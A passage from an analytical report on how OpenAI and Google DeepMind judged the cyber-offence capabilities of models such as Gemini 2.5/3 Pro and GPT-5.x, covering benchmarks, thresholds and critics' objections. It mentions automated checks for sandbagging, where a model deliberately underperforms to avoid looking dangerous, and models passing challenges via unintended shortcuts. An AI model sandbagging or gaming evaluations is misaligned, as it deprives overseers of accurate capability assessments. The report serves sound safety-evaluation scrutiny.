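|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous offence suite | Easy | 74 of 76 | 73 of 76 | Retired |
| | Medium | 11 of 13 | 13 of 13 | Retired |
| | Hard | 1 of 13 | 3 of 13 | Retired |
| Key skills | Easy | 7 of 8 | 6 of 8 | Chart only |
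| | Medium | 14 of 28 | 17 of 28 | Chart only |
| | Hard | 6 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| New end-to-end challenges | Harder than key skills | Not run | Not run | 0 of 13 |
| Alert threshold for uplift | | Reached | Reached | Reached |
| CCL for uplift | | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |

Google DeepMind found the older suite of little use for comparing models. Like the Gemini 2.0 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved nearly all of that suite's easy and medium challenges and failed nearly all the hard ones. On the key skills benchmark, it improved clearly at every level, and its success on half of that benchmark's hard challenges surprised the company.

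The model passed the alert threshold for uplift, and Google DeepMind thought a revised version might reach the CCL within a few months. It planned to test more often and speed up its work on safeguards. Google DeepMind wrote that the model was still below the uplift level because it struggled with many of the hard challenges, which were "most representative of real-world scenarios". It gave a similar reason for the autonomy level, which was still in force, writing that the model could not consistently complete about half of the medium and hard challenges.

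In both reasons, Google DeepMind identified the results that counted but did not mention cost, which was part of the definition of both CCLs. It did not say how large a saving it would expect from a model that solves 6 of 12 hard challenges, or how many solves would correspond to a tenfold saving.

Even so, the verdict on uplift was probably right. A tenfold saving means cutting costs by an average of 90% across the whole attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed half of the medium challenges, even though Google DeepMind gave it 30 to 50 attempts at each and counted a single success as a pass. A model with those gaps may save an experienced group a good deal of work, but probably not 90% of it.

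### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

Deep Think, a version of Gemini 2.5 that explores several hypotheses in parallel, came out on 1 August. Google DeepMind ran its full set of tests again because it considered the difference from earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro models exceptional. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports that the model still met the alert threshold but had reached neither cyber CCL. By then the company had introduced safeguards and was testing more often, as planned.

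Deep Think did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the medium key skills challenges and worse on the hard ones, and each model solved 27 of the 48. If Google DeepMind applied the same alert threshold to both models, it was no higher than 4 of the 12 hard challenges, if based only on those, or 27 of the 48, if based on the total. But the company may have kept Deep Think on alert because a closely related model had already passed the threshold. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had solved 1 hard challenge and 9 of the 48 overall, was presumably below the threshold, because Google DeepMind named Gemini 2.5 Pro as the first model to reach it.

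In the same model card, Google DeepMind did not always treat a model over an alert threshold as below the CCL. For CBRN, it said that it needed more study to determine whether Deep Think had reached the CCL, and it applied extra safeguards in the meantime. Its later analysis found that the model had not reached it. By giving a plain "not reached" for cyber, Google DeepMind was claiming to have ruled the capability out.

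### Gemini 3 Pro

The November report on Gemini 3 Pro was Google DeepMind's first under version 3 of the framework, and it gave more detail about the cost method. The company had studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the previous 15 years, including ransomware, espionage and attacks on national infrastructure. For each attack, it asked one or two experts to estimate the cost of every stage, and it made its own estimates of how much of each stage AI could foreseeably automate. It used these estimates, none of which it published, to interpret the test results.

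Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard key skills challenges, compared with 6 for Gemini 2.5 models. It found an unintended shortcut in two of the 11. Experts who read the transcripts concluded that it could probably have solved both in the intended way, so Google DeepMind made the cautious choice and counted them. Without those two, the score would still have been 9.

Google DeepMind acknowledged that some of the improvement came from better test conditions. Gemini 3 Pro could take more steps per attempt and had extra tools, including web search. The number of attempts probably explains little of the improvement over Gemini 2.5 Pro, because Gemini 3 Pro had 75 attempts at each challenge and the November report lists 100 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

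Google DeepMind had explained its verdict on Gemini 2.5 Pro by pointing to the many hard challenges that the model failed. It could not do the same for Gemini 3 Pro, which solved 11 of the 12. It relied instead on a new set of 13 challenges, also developed with an outside company. While the key skills challenges test single bottleneck tasks, the new ones simulate whole attacks in which the model must complete several stages in sequence, such as reconnaissance, a first break-in, mapping the network and a second break-in. They cover all seven kinds of attack in the basket. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them, and Google DeepMind wrote that these preliminary results "confirm" that the model was below the CCL.

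A critic could say that Google DeepMind replaced a test once a model had nearly passed it. In its defence, the company wrote that it built the harder set because it expected the old one to become inadequate soon. A model that can do every step separately may also still be unable to combine them. But the company did not announce in advance how many hard key skills challenges a model could solve before reaching the CCL, nor did it say how many of the 13 new challenges a model would have to complete.

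The zero is fairly strong evidence about full automation. If Google DeepMind also made 75 attempts at each new challenge, a model with a 4% chance of solving a given challenge on each attempt would fail all 75 only about 5% of the time. The company also checked samples of transcripts for faults in the test environment and ran automated checks for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly to avoid looking dangerous, and found none. Outside testers got a compatible result with a similar, earlier version of the model, which did well on easy tasks but still struggled with hard ones.

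Security experts reviewed the results and decided whether the model had reached the CCL. Google then approved the launch through internal processes that the report does not describe. The company kept its cyber safeguards in place as a precaution.

The alert threshold had become less informative by this point because all three models were above it, even though the number of hard challenges solved had risen from 6 to 11 in about five months. A gain of that size leaves little room for a safety margin on a set of only 12 challenges. Gemini 3.1 Pro later received the same verdict, reaching the alert threshold but not the CCL, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*.

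### From solve counts to costs

Google DeepMind recognized in its Gemini 2.5 report that the number of challenges a model solves alone cannot always show whether it provides uplift. It used the older CTF suite only for the autonomy level. A poor score could rule out full automation but not uplift, because the model might still speed up human attackers in stages the suite did not cover.

The company treated the key skills benchmark as a better proxy because it tests skills from across the attack. It reasoned that a model that automates those skills, even partly, reduces the resources an attacker needs. This is plausible, but it doesn't establish the size of the reduction. Estimating the reduction in version 2 from a solve count would also require knowing what resources each stage takes, which challenges represent it, and how much work remains for a human when the model solves those challenges.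 Version 3 further requires an estimate of how many additional severe attacks would result from the reduction.

The end-to-end challenges close one gap, since they cover all seven kinds of attack. But they are graded on whether the model finishes, and an attacker can benefit from a model that doesn't. Suppose a model cuts the cost of every stage of an attack by 95%, except for one stage that it cannot do, which accounts for 5% of the original cost. It would fail every end-to-end challenge that included this stage. For a group that could handle the stage itself, the attack would cost 0.95 × 5% + 5% = 9.75% of the original, a saving of more than tenfold. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the attackers in the GTG-1002 campaign divided the work with a model in this way.

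So Gemini 3 Pro's score of 0 out of 13 would have been good evidence that it was below the old autonomy level, which Google DeepMind had just dropped. The score is weaker evidence about uplift, the only cyber level that remained. The number of stages the model completed before failing would have been more relevant to uplift, but the report gives only the number of challenges it finished.

Solve counts can also exaggerate uplift. A single success in 75 attempts may be of little use on a live network, and an expert may already be able to do the same task quickly with ordinary tools. Gemini 3 Pro's 11 solves out of 12 therefore do not show that it had reached the CCL either.

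Experiments with human attackers would measure the saving more directly. Google DeepMind used experiments with people in two other areas of the Gemini 3 Pro report. One was a manipulation study with 610 participants, and the other was an outside laboratory trial, with preliminary results, of whether AI helps novices with biological work. The report's cyber section describes no such experiment. The closest evidence is the outside testers' finding that Gemini 3 Pro was faster than human baselines on certain tasks, such as basic reverse engineering. Time saved on a task directly affects the cost of an attack, but Google DeepMind did not report how much faster the model was.

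## August to December 2025: OpenAI requires success on three tests

Between August and December 2025, OpenAI gave four more releases the verdict "not High" in cybersecurity. It had explained its April verdict on o3 by naming two tests the model failed. In November, it published a rule for combining test results: a model had to excel on professional CTFs, CVE-Bench and the cyber range before OpenAI would consider it High.

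| Model | Model report dated | Professional CTFs | CVE-Bench | Range scenarios passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August | 27% | Not reported | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 18 November | 76% | About 80% | 6 of 8, and 1 in part |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December | Chart only | About 69% | 6 of 9 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 18 December | Chart only, highest so far | 87% | 8 of 11 |

The two CTF percentages come from OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), and the 87% comes from a model report OpenAI published in February 2026. OpenAI showed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's CVE-Bench result in a chart, which Zvi Mowshowitz read as 80%. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 scored 11 points lower. The last column can't be read as a trend because OpenAI kept adding scenarios.

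### GPT-5

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) covers a family of models and reports two kinds of cyber test, CTFs and the range. The main reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, did about as well as o3 on both. OpenAI had expanded the range from two scenarios to five and ran each one 30 times. gpt-5-thinking solved none of them without help, but it occasionally solved two of the easier ones when given a rough plan as a hint.

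The smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini did better. It solved one easy scenario twice without help, and with hints it was the first model to solve the online retailer scenario, which o3 had failed to solve. OpenAI thought the smaller model probably did better because the larger one typically made shorter attempts. If so, the larger model's score of zero may partly reflect how soon it stopped rather than its ability.

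OpenAI judged that these results did not establish significant cyber risk. The one scenario that gpt-5-thinking-mini solved alone required little planning or depth of skill, and the model needed considerable help with the others. Neither test gave OpenAI much reason to consider High, so it did not need a rule for combining the test results to reach this verdict.

The August results also show that a run of failures is weak evidence that a model can't complete a task. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) introduced ChatGPT agent in July as a combination of deep research and a system that operates a web browser. The agent failed the same easy scenario in all 16 of its July trials. When OpenAI increased the number of trials to 30, the agent succeeded once. By the standard formula, this raised its pass@12 score from zero to 40%.

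### Why the CTF score fell from 59% to 27%

OpenAI changed its professional CTF challenges in July, so GPT-5's 27% is not directly comparable with the 59% reported for o3 in April. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) explains that the new set included more recent competitions, had a better balance of challenge types at each level of difficulty, and left out tasks that were trivial or did not test meaningful skills. The metric probably did not cause the lower score, because OpenAI described it in August as it had for deep research in February.

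In the August report, OpenAI also ran o3 on the new set. Of the models compared, o3 had the highest professional score, but OpenAI described gpt-5-thinking as comparable. So o3's score must have fallen far below 59%, even though the model was essentially the same.

The rise from 27% to 76% is a fairer comparison, since OpenAI listed no further changes to the CTFs between August and November. Some of the gain came from compaction, which lets GPT-5.1-Codex-Max continue a task after filling its context window. OpenAI allowed it up to ten windows per task. This part of the gain was a real increase in ability, because an attacker using the model would also benefit from compaction. But compaction doesn't explain the whole rise, because GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was the first model OpenAI trained to use it, and the earlier GPT-5-Codex had already reached 50%, by Mowshowitz's reading of the chart.

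The change of challenges also invalidates any cut-offs inferred from the old scores. Deep research scored 70% on the old set without reaching High, but 70% on the new set would be a much better result.

### The rule

To turn its High threshold into tests, OpenAI analysed past incidents in which attackers had caused severe harm by either of the routes the threshold covers, carrying out whole attacks or finding and exploiting flaws. It found that every incident had required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, carrying an attack through to its goal, and working consistently enough to scale up the damage or avoid detection. OpenAI then chose three tests associated with these skills.

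| Test | Skill | How OpenAI scored it | Limitations OpenAI listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional CTFs | Discovering exploits | pass@12 | Scripted routes and isolated skills, with no need to plan a campaign or adapt to an opponent |
| CVE-Bench | Consistency | pass@1 | Web applications only, whose flaws have less operational relevance than flaws deep in an operating system |
| Cyber range | Whole attacks | At least one success in 16 trials of each scenario | No defences or monitoring that could disrupt the model, and fewer distractions than a real network |

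OpenAI made only CVE-Bench's role explicit. In November, it labelled both other tests "Vulnerability Identification & Exploitation", but by February 2026 it had relabelled the cyber range as a test of end-to-end operations.

CVE-Bench is a public benchmark of real flaws in free and open-source web applications. OpenAI ran 34 of the 40 challenges, giving the model a general goal but no description of the flaw. The model had to probe the application remotely, without seeing the source code. OpenAI's security experts considered the flaws relatively straightforward, so the benchmark mainly tested how reliably a model would find and exploit them.

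OpenAI wrote that, because of the limitations in the table, excelling on all three tests is "necessary but not sufficient" for High. Under this rule, a model that falls short on any one test cannot be High, however well it does on the others. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and OpenAI's leadership still have to decide whether a model that excels on all three is High.

OpenAI doesn't state a pass mark for any of the tests. Nor does it define "excelling" on the range, where a model could pass most scenarios but fail the hardest. Readers therefore have to take OpenAI's word for which tests a model failed before they can check whether the verdict follows the rule.

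#### From either ability to all three skills

A model would meet the written threshold for High if it automated finding and exploiting useful flaws, even if it could not navigate a company's network. The November rule would exclude the same model from High because it would fail the cyber range test.

OpenAI justified this requirement with an analysis of past incidents, but it did not publish the analysis or name the incidents. Even if the analysis is right about which skills the attackers needed, attackers don't have to get all of them from the model. A criminal group that already knows how to move through networks could do far more damage with a model that supplied only the exploits. The SAG may have had a similar concern, since it recommended considering ways to evaluate cyber harm beyond the two routes in the framework.

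The rule's treatment of failures makes sense if each test is easier than a real attack, since a model that fails the easier task is unlikely to manage the harder one. Most of the limitations OpenAI listed make the tests easier, but CVE-Bench was harder than a real attack in one respect. OpenAI withheld the applications' source code, which an attacker could give the model because the applications are open-source. With the code, a model might find a flaw that it would miss from the outside.

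Requiring three successes also increases the chance of missing a dangerous model. Suppose a model really is High but, because test results vary, has a 90% chance of reaching each pass mark. If the results are independent, it will reach all three only 73% of the time.

### GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model for long programming tasks, was the first that OpenAI judged by the published rule. OpenAI called its performance strong on both CTFs and CVE-Bench but said that neither result reached the threshold for potentially High capability. Either shortfall alone would have ruled out High. In its main explanation, OpenAI cited only CVE-Bench, where the model was not consistent enough.

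The range results showed the clearest progress since April. The model passed six of the eight scenarios, including the online retailer, without help. It also reached the goal of a seventh, but OpenAI recorded this as "PARTIAL" because the model exploited an unintended misconfiguration. It failed the most sophisticated scenario, which involved an unstable connection to one machine and required gaining full control of another. OpenAI did not say whether these results met its requirement for the range.

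The SAG reviewed "the totality of the evidence", found that the model did not meet the criteria for High, and made its recommendation to OpenAI's leadership. It also recommended harder cyber tests and faster investment in safeguards. OpenAI expected models to cross the threshold in the near future.

#### How much consistency matters

OpenAI argued that even occasional mistakes, if they form a consistent pattern, are incompatible with cyber operations at scale. The arithmetic of long attacks supports this. If an operation has ten steps and a model succeeds at each 87% of the time, it will complete all ten only about 25% of the time, unless it can recover from its mistakes. At 99% per step, it would succeed about 90% of the time. Mistakes can also alert defenders.

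But consistency matters less if the attacker can try again. If attempts are independent, a model that exploits a flaw 87% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in two attempts. A criminal who scans thousands of poorly monitored websites may not care about failed attempts.

CVE-Bench is also an imperfect measure of consistency. A model that always solves the same 27 of the 34 challenges and never the other seven scores 79%, nearly the same as a model that solves each challenge in about four out of five attempts. The first model is reliable on the flaws it can handle, and an attacker could learn which targets it works on. OpenAI would have had to publish how often the model solved each challenge to distinguish the two cases.

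### GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex

OpenAI wrote in December that GPT-5.2 did not have "a plausible chance" of reaching High. GPT-5.2 Thinking again fell short of the CTF threshold. On CVE-Bench it scored 8 points higher than GPT-5.1 Thinking but 11 points lower than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which could work across several context windows. It passed six of nine range scenarios, compared with seven for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. These results support the verdict, but OpenAI's wording is strong for a model it placed at around the same level as one it had described as approaching the threshold.

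A week later OpenAI released GPT-5.2-Codex, a version of GPT-5.2 for programming. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) reports the company's best professional CTF score so far, and this time OpenAI did not say that the score missed the threshold. GPT-5.2-Codex had probably reached the threshold, because OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model to pass all three tests, matched its CTF score.

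GPT-5.2-Codex passed 8 of 11 scenarios (72.7%) on the range, while its predecessor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, passed 9 (81.8%). But OpenAI did not give the lower score as a reason for the verdict. It wrote that the SAG and the leadership had determined that the model did not meet "the level of consistency needed", which OpenAI measured with CVE-Bench. It is unknown whether 8 of 11 would have been enough for the range.

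The difference on the range is too small to mean much. A model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 trials, so one with a 5% chance of success per trial would pass 56% of the time. GPT-5.2-Codex failed two scenarios that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had passed, and passed one that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had failed. OpenAI counted that one as a full pass even though GPT-5.2-Codex solved it by an unintended route. In November, it had given GPT-5.1-Codex-Max only partial credit for an unintended solution to the same scenario. Without that pass, GPT-5.2-Codex would have scored 63.6%, the same as GPT-5.2 Thinking.

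The margin on CVE-Bench was also small. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% and did not pass, while OpenAI counted GPT-5.3-Codex's 90% as a pass seven weeks later. If OpenAI used the same pass mark for both, it was above 87% and no higher than 90%. OpenAI ran each of the 34 challenges three times (102 runs), so the two scores differed by about three successful runs. Because one failed test rules out High, the verdict can depend heavily on a difference that small.

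### What Irregular found

Irregular tested all four models on its own challenges. The table gives the average success rates that OpenAI published.

| Model | Network attacks | Finding and exploiting flaws | Avoiding detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, up to 50 turns | 49% | 35% | 51% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 37% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-5.2, up to 1,000 turns | 100% | 83% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, up to 1,000 turns, medium and hard challenges only | 79% | 80% | 49% |

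In August, GPT-5 solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. OpenAI reported Irregular's conclusion that the model would give only limited assistance to a moderately skilled attacker and provided neither of the abilities in the High threshold. Irregular's *Evaluating GPT-5's Cybersecurity Capabilities* adds that the model sometimes identified the right approach but did not follow it, either because it rated the approach unlikely to work or because it pursued simpler ideas that failed. Irregular considered the model capable of sophisticated work but unreliable, and OpenAI emphasized this unreliability in its later verdicts.

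Irregular's November results conflict with OpenAI's. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did far better than GPT-5 on OpenAI's tests, but about the same or slightly worse on Irregular's. It solved 9 of Irregular's 17 medium challenges and none of the 6 hard ones, while GPT-5 solved 11 medium and 1 hard. OpenAI explained that Irregular had not had time to experiment extensively with compaction. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, asked why the company couldn't have waited a few more days. Limited use of compaction could explain why Irregular saw no improvement, but it is less clear why the newer model would do worse. With so few challenges, the difference may be due to chance.

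Irregular again concluded that the model would give only limited help and that the results did not suggest it could automate attacks on reasonably hardened targets. Irregular's conclusion agreed with OpenAI's verdict but rested on tests that probably understated the model's abilities. The SAG's recommendations included continuing to ensure that outside testers could elicit a model's abilities.

The December scores were much higher, partly because Irregular allowed 1,000 turns per challenge, up from 50 in August. OpenAI published these scores without a breakdown by difficulty, which made them harder to interpret, and no longer included a conclusion from Irregular about the High threshold. The scores also depended on test conditions. When Irregular retested GPT-5.2-Codex for comparison with its successor, OpenAI reported 68% on network attacks instead of 79%.

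Irregular also measured cost, and for GPT-5.2-Codex OpenAI reported an average per success of $5.90 in finding and exploiting flaws and $32.80 in network attacks. At these prices, an attacker loses little money on failed attempts, though they could expose him.

The best published evidence that GPT-5.2-Codex was not High was its failure to solve anything on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's benchmark of multi-stage attacks. Irregular's results were not part of the three-test rule, so they could affect a verdict only through the SAG's review of all the evidence, and OpenAI did not say how much weight they received. A zero on CyScenarioBench was evidently not decisive, since OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High even though it also solved nothing there.

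### Should success on every test mean High?

Mowshowitz objected to the "not sufficient" half of the rule. He thought a developer should treat a model as at least High if it excels at every test the developer gives it, and that a developer who disagrees needs a harder test. In his view, the results for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (76%, 80% and 7 of 8 scenarios) should either have triggered the next level of concern or shown that OpenAI's tests were too easy. He gave the model credit for the scenario it solved by an unintended route because he considered such a solution no less worrying.

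OpenAI has a good case for its position. The threshold refers to reasonably hardened targets, and none of the three tests included one. OpenAI disclosed this gap, and the SAG accepted part of Mowshowitz's argument when it asked for harder tests. OpenAI also did not consider GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to have succeeded on every test, so this half of the rule did not determine the verdict.

But harder tests take time to build, and OpenAI needs a verdict for each model in the meantime. The rule doesn't cover what to assume when a model has passed every available test and no harder one exists. In biology, OpenAI had already taken the cautious approach, treating GPT-5 as High while acknowledging that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model had reached the threshold. If OpenAI took the same approach to cyber, three passes would make High the default, and the SAG would need a positive reason to decide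 otherwise. Mowshowitz's argument is strongest as a case for that default, because once a model passes all of a developer's tests, the developer can no longer use them to rule the capability out.

### Planning as though each model could be High

On 10 December, the day before it published the GPT-5.2 verdict, OpenAI announced that it was "planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach 'High'" in cybersecurity. The safeguards it described were training models to refuse clearly harmful requests, monitoring for misuse, blocking suspicious output or sending the request to a weaker model, and hiring experts to try to defeat the protections. It also planned to give vetted defenders access to stronger capabilities.

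This was a commitment to prepare for High, and it did not change any verdict. A day later, OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had no plausible chance of reaching High.

The announcement also described High differently. A model would qualify if it could find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and write exploits that work on them remotely, or if it could "meaningfully assist" with sophisticated, hard-to-detect intrusions into companies or industrial systems. OpenAI repeated this description in the GPT-5.2 report as a concrete explanation of the threshold. But assisting with an intrusion is much easier than automating one, and a model could assist while failing every range scenario. The three tests measured what a model could do alone, so they could not rule out High under this description.

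OpenAI released GPT-5.2-Codex on 18 December. *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (OpenAI, 2025) repeated the commitment and said that the company had added safeguards because of the model's greater cyber capabilities. Paying ChatGPT users got access that day, and OpenAI planned to let outside developers use the model in their software in the following weeks. It also began an invitation-only pilot to give security professionals more permissive models.

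## The criticism that the verdicts were not explained, and the replies

By the end of 2025, readers knew which three tests OpenAI used to rule out High, but not what score a model needed on any of them. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes the blog AI Lab Watch, had complained about such gaps that June in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025). He argued that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind usually failed to explain why their test results, which often looked strong, meant their models were safe. He wanted each company to say how it interpreted its results and what would change its conclusion. He thought this should be easy, but accepted that his other requests, better elicitation and some real accountability, would be harder.

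Stein-Perlman's example from OpenAI was the April verdict on o3 and o4-mini, which rested partly on the models' failure to "sufficiently succeed" on professional CTFs. He objected that deep research had scored 70% on the professional challenges and that OpenAI had never said what score would indicate danger. He mistakenly wrote that deep research had no internet access when it scored 70%; it scored 70% with browsing and 47% offline. This error weakens his example, but he was right that OpenAI had published no cut-off.

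He was milder about Google DeepMind. He accepted that Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores were low enough to suggest it was not dangerous, and objected only that the company gave no thresholds and did not say what would change its mind. He had been harsher in a companion post, *new website analyzing ai companies model evals*, where he suspected that better elicitation might well have revealed dangerous abilities. Google DeepMind had ruled out internet access, but he complained that the model card did not mention other tools or state the number of attempts. The company's technical report on Gemini 2.5 supplies one of these details, giving 30 to 50 attempts per challenge.

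The criticism of Anthropic was the best supported. Stein-Perlman pointed out that the company gave no cyber range scores for Claude Opus 4, though it treated ranges as a key indicator. He inferred from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results that Opus 4's scores must have been high. Anthropic disclosed more in September, when it named five ranges that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed, but in November it published no range results for Opus 4.5.

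One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) noted the same weakness, writing that reasoning "explicitly linking a given evaluation or experimental procedure to the risk" was usually absent. The index still gave its three highest grades for risk assessment to Anthropic (C+), OpenAI (C) and Google DeepMind (C−).

Critics often treat four separate complaints as one: that the developer does not publish its rule for reaching a verdict, that its tests do not measure what the threshold describes, that the scores understate the model's ability, and that the company decides alone. A developer could fix one of these without fixing the others, for example by publishing an exact pass mark for a test that measures the wrong thing.

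### The rule is not public

In June 2025 this complaint was true of all three companies' cyber verdicts. By December, OpenAI had published its three-test rule, so outsiders could see that the company had broken it if a model was classified as High after falling short on one of the tests. Google DeepMind had also said which results it relied on, first the hard key skills challenges and then the 13 end-to-end ones. None of the three companies gave a pass mark.

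Anthropic published thresholds for its biology tests, which shows that a developer can disclose such numbers. Doing so is useful because it lets outsiders challenge them. Stein-Perlman, for example, called two of Anthropic's thresholds absurd. Nobody could make a similar objection to OpenAI's pass mark on CVE-Bench, because OpenAI had not published it.

Outsiders can't easily make up for the missing explanations by comparing companies either. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) lists nine benchmarks that its members cite in connection with cyber. Only SWE-bench Verified is listed for all three developers, and it tests ordinary programming.

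### The tests do not measure what the threshold describes

Several thresholds concern the help a model gives human attackers, which a controlled uplift trial measures directly. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind apparently reported no such trial for cyber in 2024 or 2025. Their main model reports from those years do not describe one, and in the Frontier Model Forum's list of published cyber evaluations, only Meta's entries include an uplift study. The Forum says its list is not comprehensive, so one of the three may have run a trial that it did not publish.

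Such a trial was feasible. Meta's 2024 study involved 62 volunteers for two hours each. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* reports that Meta recorded whether they completed each of four phases of an attack, from reconnaissance to gaining higher privileges, and how long each phase took. OpenAI needed this kind of data for its Medium threshold, which depended on time saved. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) also mentions "expert, human-in-the-loop studies" of cyber risk, although such studies need not have a control group.

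The developers' best defence is that trials are slow. Aguirre and colleagues ran their trial from September 2025 to January 2026, and newer agents overtook the results within weeks of publication. No company could do this for every release, but a developer could run one trial, use it to estimate how much time a model with a given CTF score saves people, and apply that estimate to later models until it became unreliable.

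#### Capability and risk

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue more broadly, in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, that even an accurate measurement of a model's ability does not establish how dangerous the model is. A risk assessment normally identifies a hazard and estimates how often it will occur and how much damage it will do. A benchmark identifies the hazard and helps estimate its frequency, because attackers are more likely to use a model that works, but it does not help estimate the damage.

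Their main example is phishing. The FBI's complaint centre saw no notable increase in phishing reports from 2022 to 2023, even though language models write convincing emails and ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Another group that tracks phishing recorded a sharp fall after March 2023, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away internet domains. Writing the emails was therefore probably not what limited phishing. Tests of how fluent the emails are may also measure the wrong skill, since some scammers are thought to write crude messages on purpose so that only the most gullible people reply.

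Lukošiūtė and Swanda propose estimating frequency and impact separately. An attacker is more likely to adopt a tool if it:

- cuts costs
- allows many attacks at once
- requires little expertise
- helps avoid defences, or at least doesn't make detection more likely.

The impact depends on who the attackers are, whether the tool makes new kinds of attack possible, and whether it lets more people attack. The two researchers also want evaluators to compare models with what attackers can do using existing tools, and to include costs.

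They tried this on chatbots used as hackers' assistants. They wrote 100 technical questions that an attacker might ask, phrased them neutrally, and put them to three models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied with at least 90% of them, and answered 55%, 52% and 33% correctly. Lukošiūtė and Swanda judged the risk only moderate, because the chatbots sped up known techniques without greatly reducing costs, and users still needed technical knowledge.

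However, the two researchers did not quantify frequency or impact, so another analyst could call the risk high from the same results. Their approach makes a verdict more relevant to actual harm but harder to reproduce, because it adds questions that need judgement. Google DeepMind accepted a similar trade-off in September 2025, when it replaced a tenfold cost saving with expected harm as its criterion.

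Attackers' behaviour can also change faster than researchers can gather evidence about it. The phishing figures describe the first years of chatbots, and by late 2025 Anthropic was reporting the GTG-1002 campaign. Lukošiūtė and Swanda concede that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will become threats, and that broad capability tests may therefore give early warning, but they argue that researchers still have to set priorities.

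Both kinds of test also leave out defenders. Sperisen and colleagues point out that a CTF measures only the attacker's side, and that AI may be helping defenders too.

### The scores understate what models can do

*new website analyzing ai companies model evals* gives an example of weak elicitation. On a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported a score of 24% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while METR had already got 51% from an older Claude model. Stein-Perlman admitted that METR's reporting of its results was complicated and that he had not investigated the difference. He also cited a Google DeepMind test of AI research ability where the score rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts.

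Neither example comes from a cyber test, and the objection about attempts applies less to those. OpenAI generally gave models 12 attempts at each CTF, Anthropic gave the Claude 4 models 30, and Google DeepMind gave Gemini 2.5 Pro at least 30. If anything, scores from that many attempts may overstate how useful a model is against a live network.

Other evidence supports the complaint. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions third parties who reportedly used scaffolding to reveal greater cyber abilities than pre-deployment tests had found. It adds that a model may fail a test at a point where a human could easily have helped. The developers' own reports contain similar signs, such as the smaller GPT-5 model's better results on the cyber range. Anthropic also suspected that its tests of Sonnet 4.5 had missed considerable ability.

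The size of the error matters most near a threshold. GPT-4o solved 1% of OpenAI's professional challenges, so correcting even a large error would probably not have raised its rating to High. GPT-5.2-Codex missed a pass mark by a few points at most, so a small improvement in elicitation could have changed the result.

A score can also understate a model's hacking ability while making the model seem more dangerous than it is. For instance, better prompting might raise the model's success rate on exploits from 40% to 70%, but this would matter little to criminals whose main difficulty is laundering the money. The complaint about elicitation is therefore compatible with the one made by Lukošiūtė and Swanda, although they would change a verdict in opposite directions.

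### The company decides alone

Stein-Perlman complained that no mechanism held companies accountable for running their tests well or interpreting them correctly. He added that outside evaluations sometimes suggested stronger abilities than the companies' own evaluations did. In cyber, outsiders tested many of the models, and Irregular's conclusions about o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max agreed with OpenAI's verdicts. But Irregular is a commercial firm that works with the companies it evaluates.

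Outside testers supplied evidence, but executives or internal bodies at each company reached the verdict, and the testers could not overturn it. The Frontier Model Forum comes close to conceding that this is a problem. It writes that developers can be open about their thresholds and decision processes, but that deciding how much risk is acceptable requires input from security experts, policymakers and others.

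Publishing the rule would not solve this problem, because a company could still apply it dishonestly. An independent body could check a verdict against confidential pass marks, and the public would then have to trust that body instead of the company.

Stein-Perlman also doubted that test results had much effect on companies' safeguards. OpenAI's Medium rating for deep research fits this view, since it led to little change. Google DeepMind's response to Gemini 2.5 Pro fits it less well, because the company tested more often and introduced safeguards after the model passed its alert threshold.

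### Reasons not to publish a fixed cut-off

Cut-offs go out of date quickly. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* puts the top score on Cybench, the public CTF benchmark, at 10% in early 2024 and 82% in November 2025. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a benchmark can no longer detect meaningful improvement once scores are that high. Developers then have to replace it, as OpenAI did with its professional CTFs in July 2025. o3 would have exceeded a fixed 50% cut-off in April and fallen below it in August, although the model was essentially the same.

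This is a good argument against writing a number into a safety framework meant to last for years, but a weaker one against putting a number in each model report, where it would apply only to that version of the test. Anthropic did something like this in February 2025, when it wrote that a biology benchmark was saturated and could no longer rule out danger. Stein-Perlman pointed out that Anthropic then omitted the warning from its Claude 4 report.

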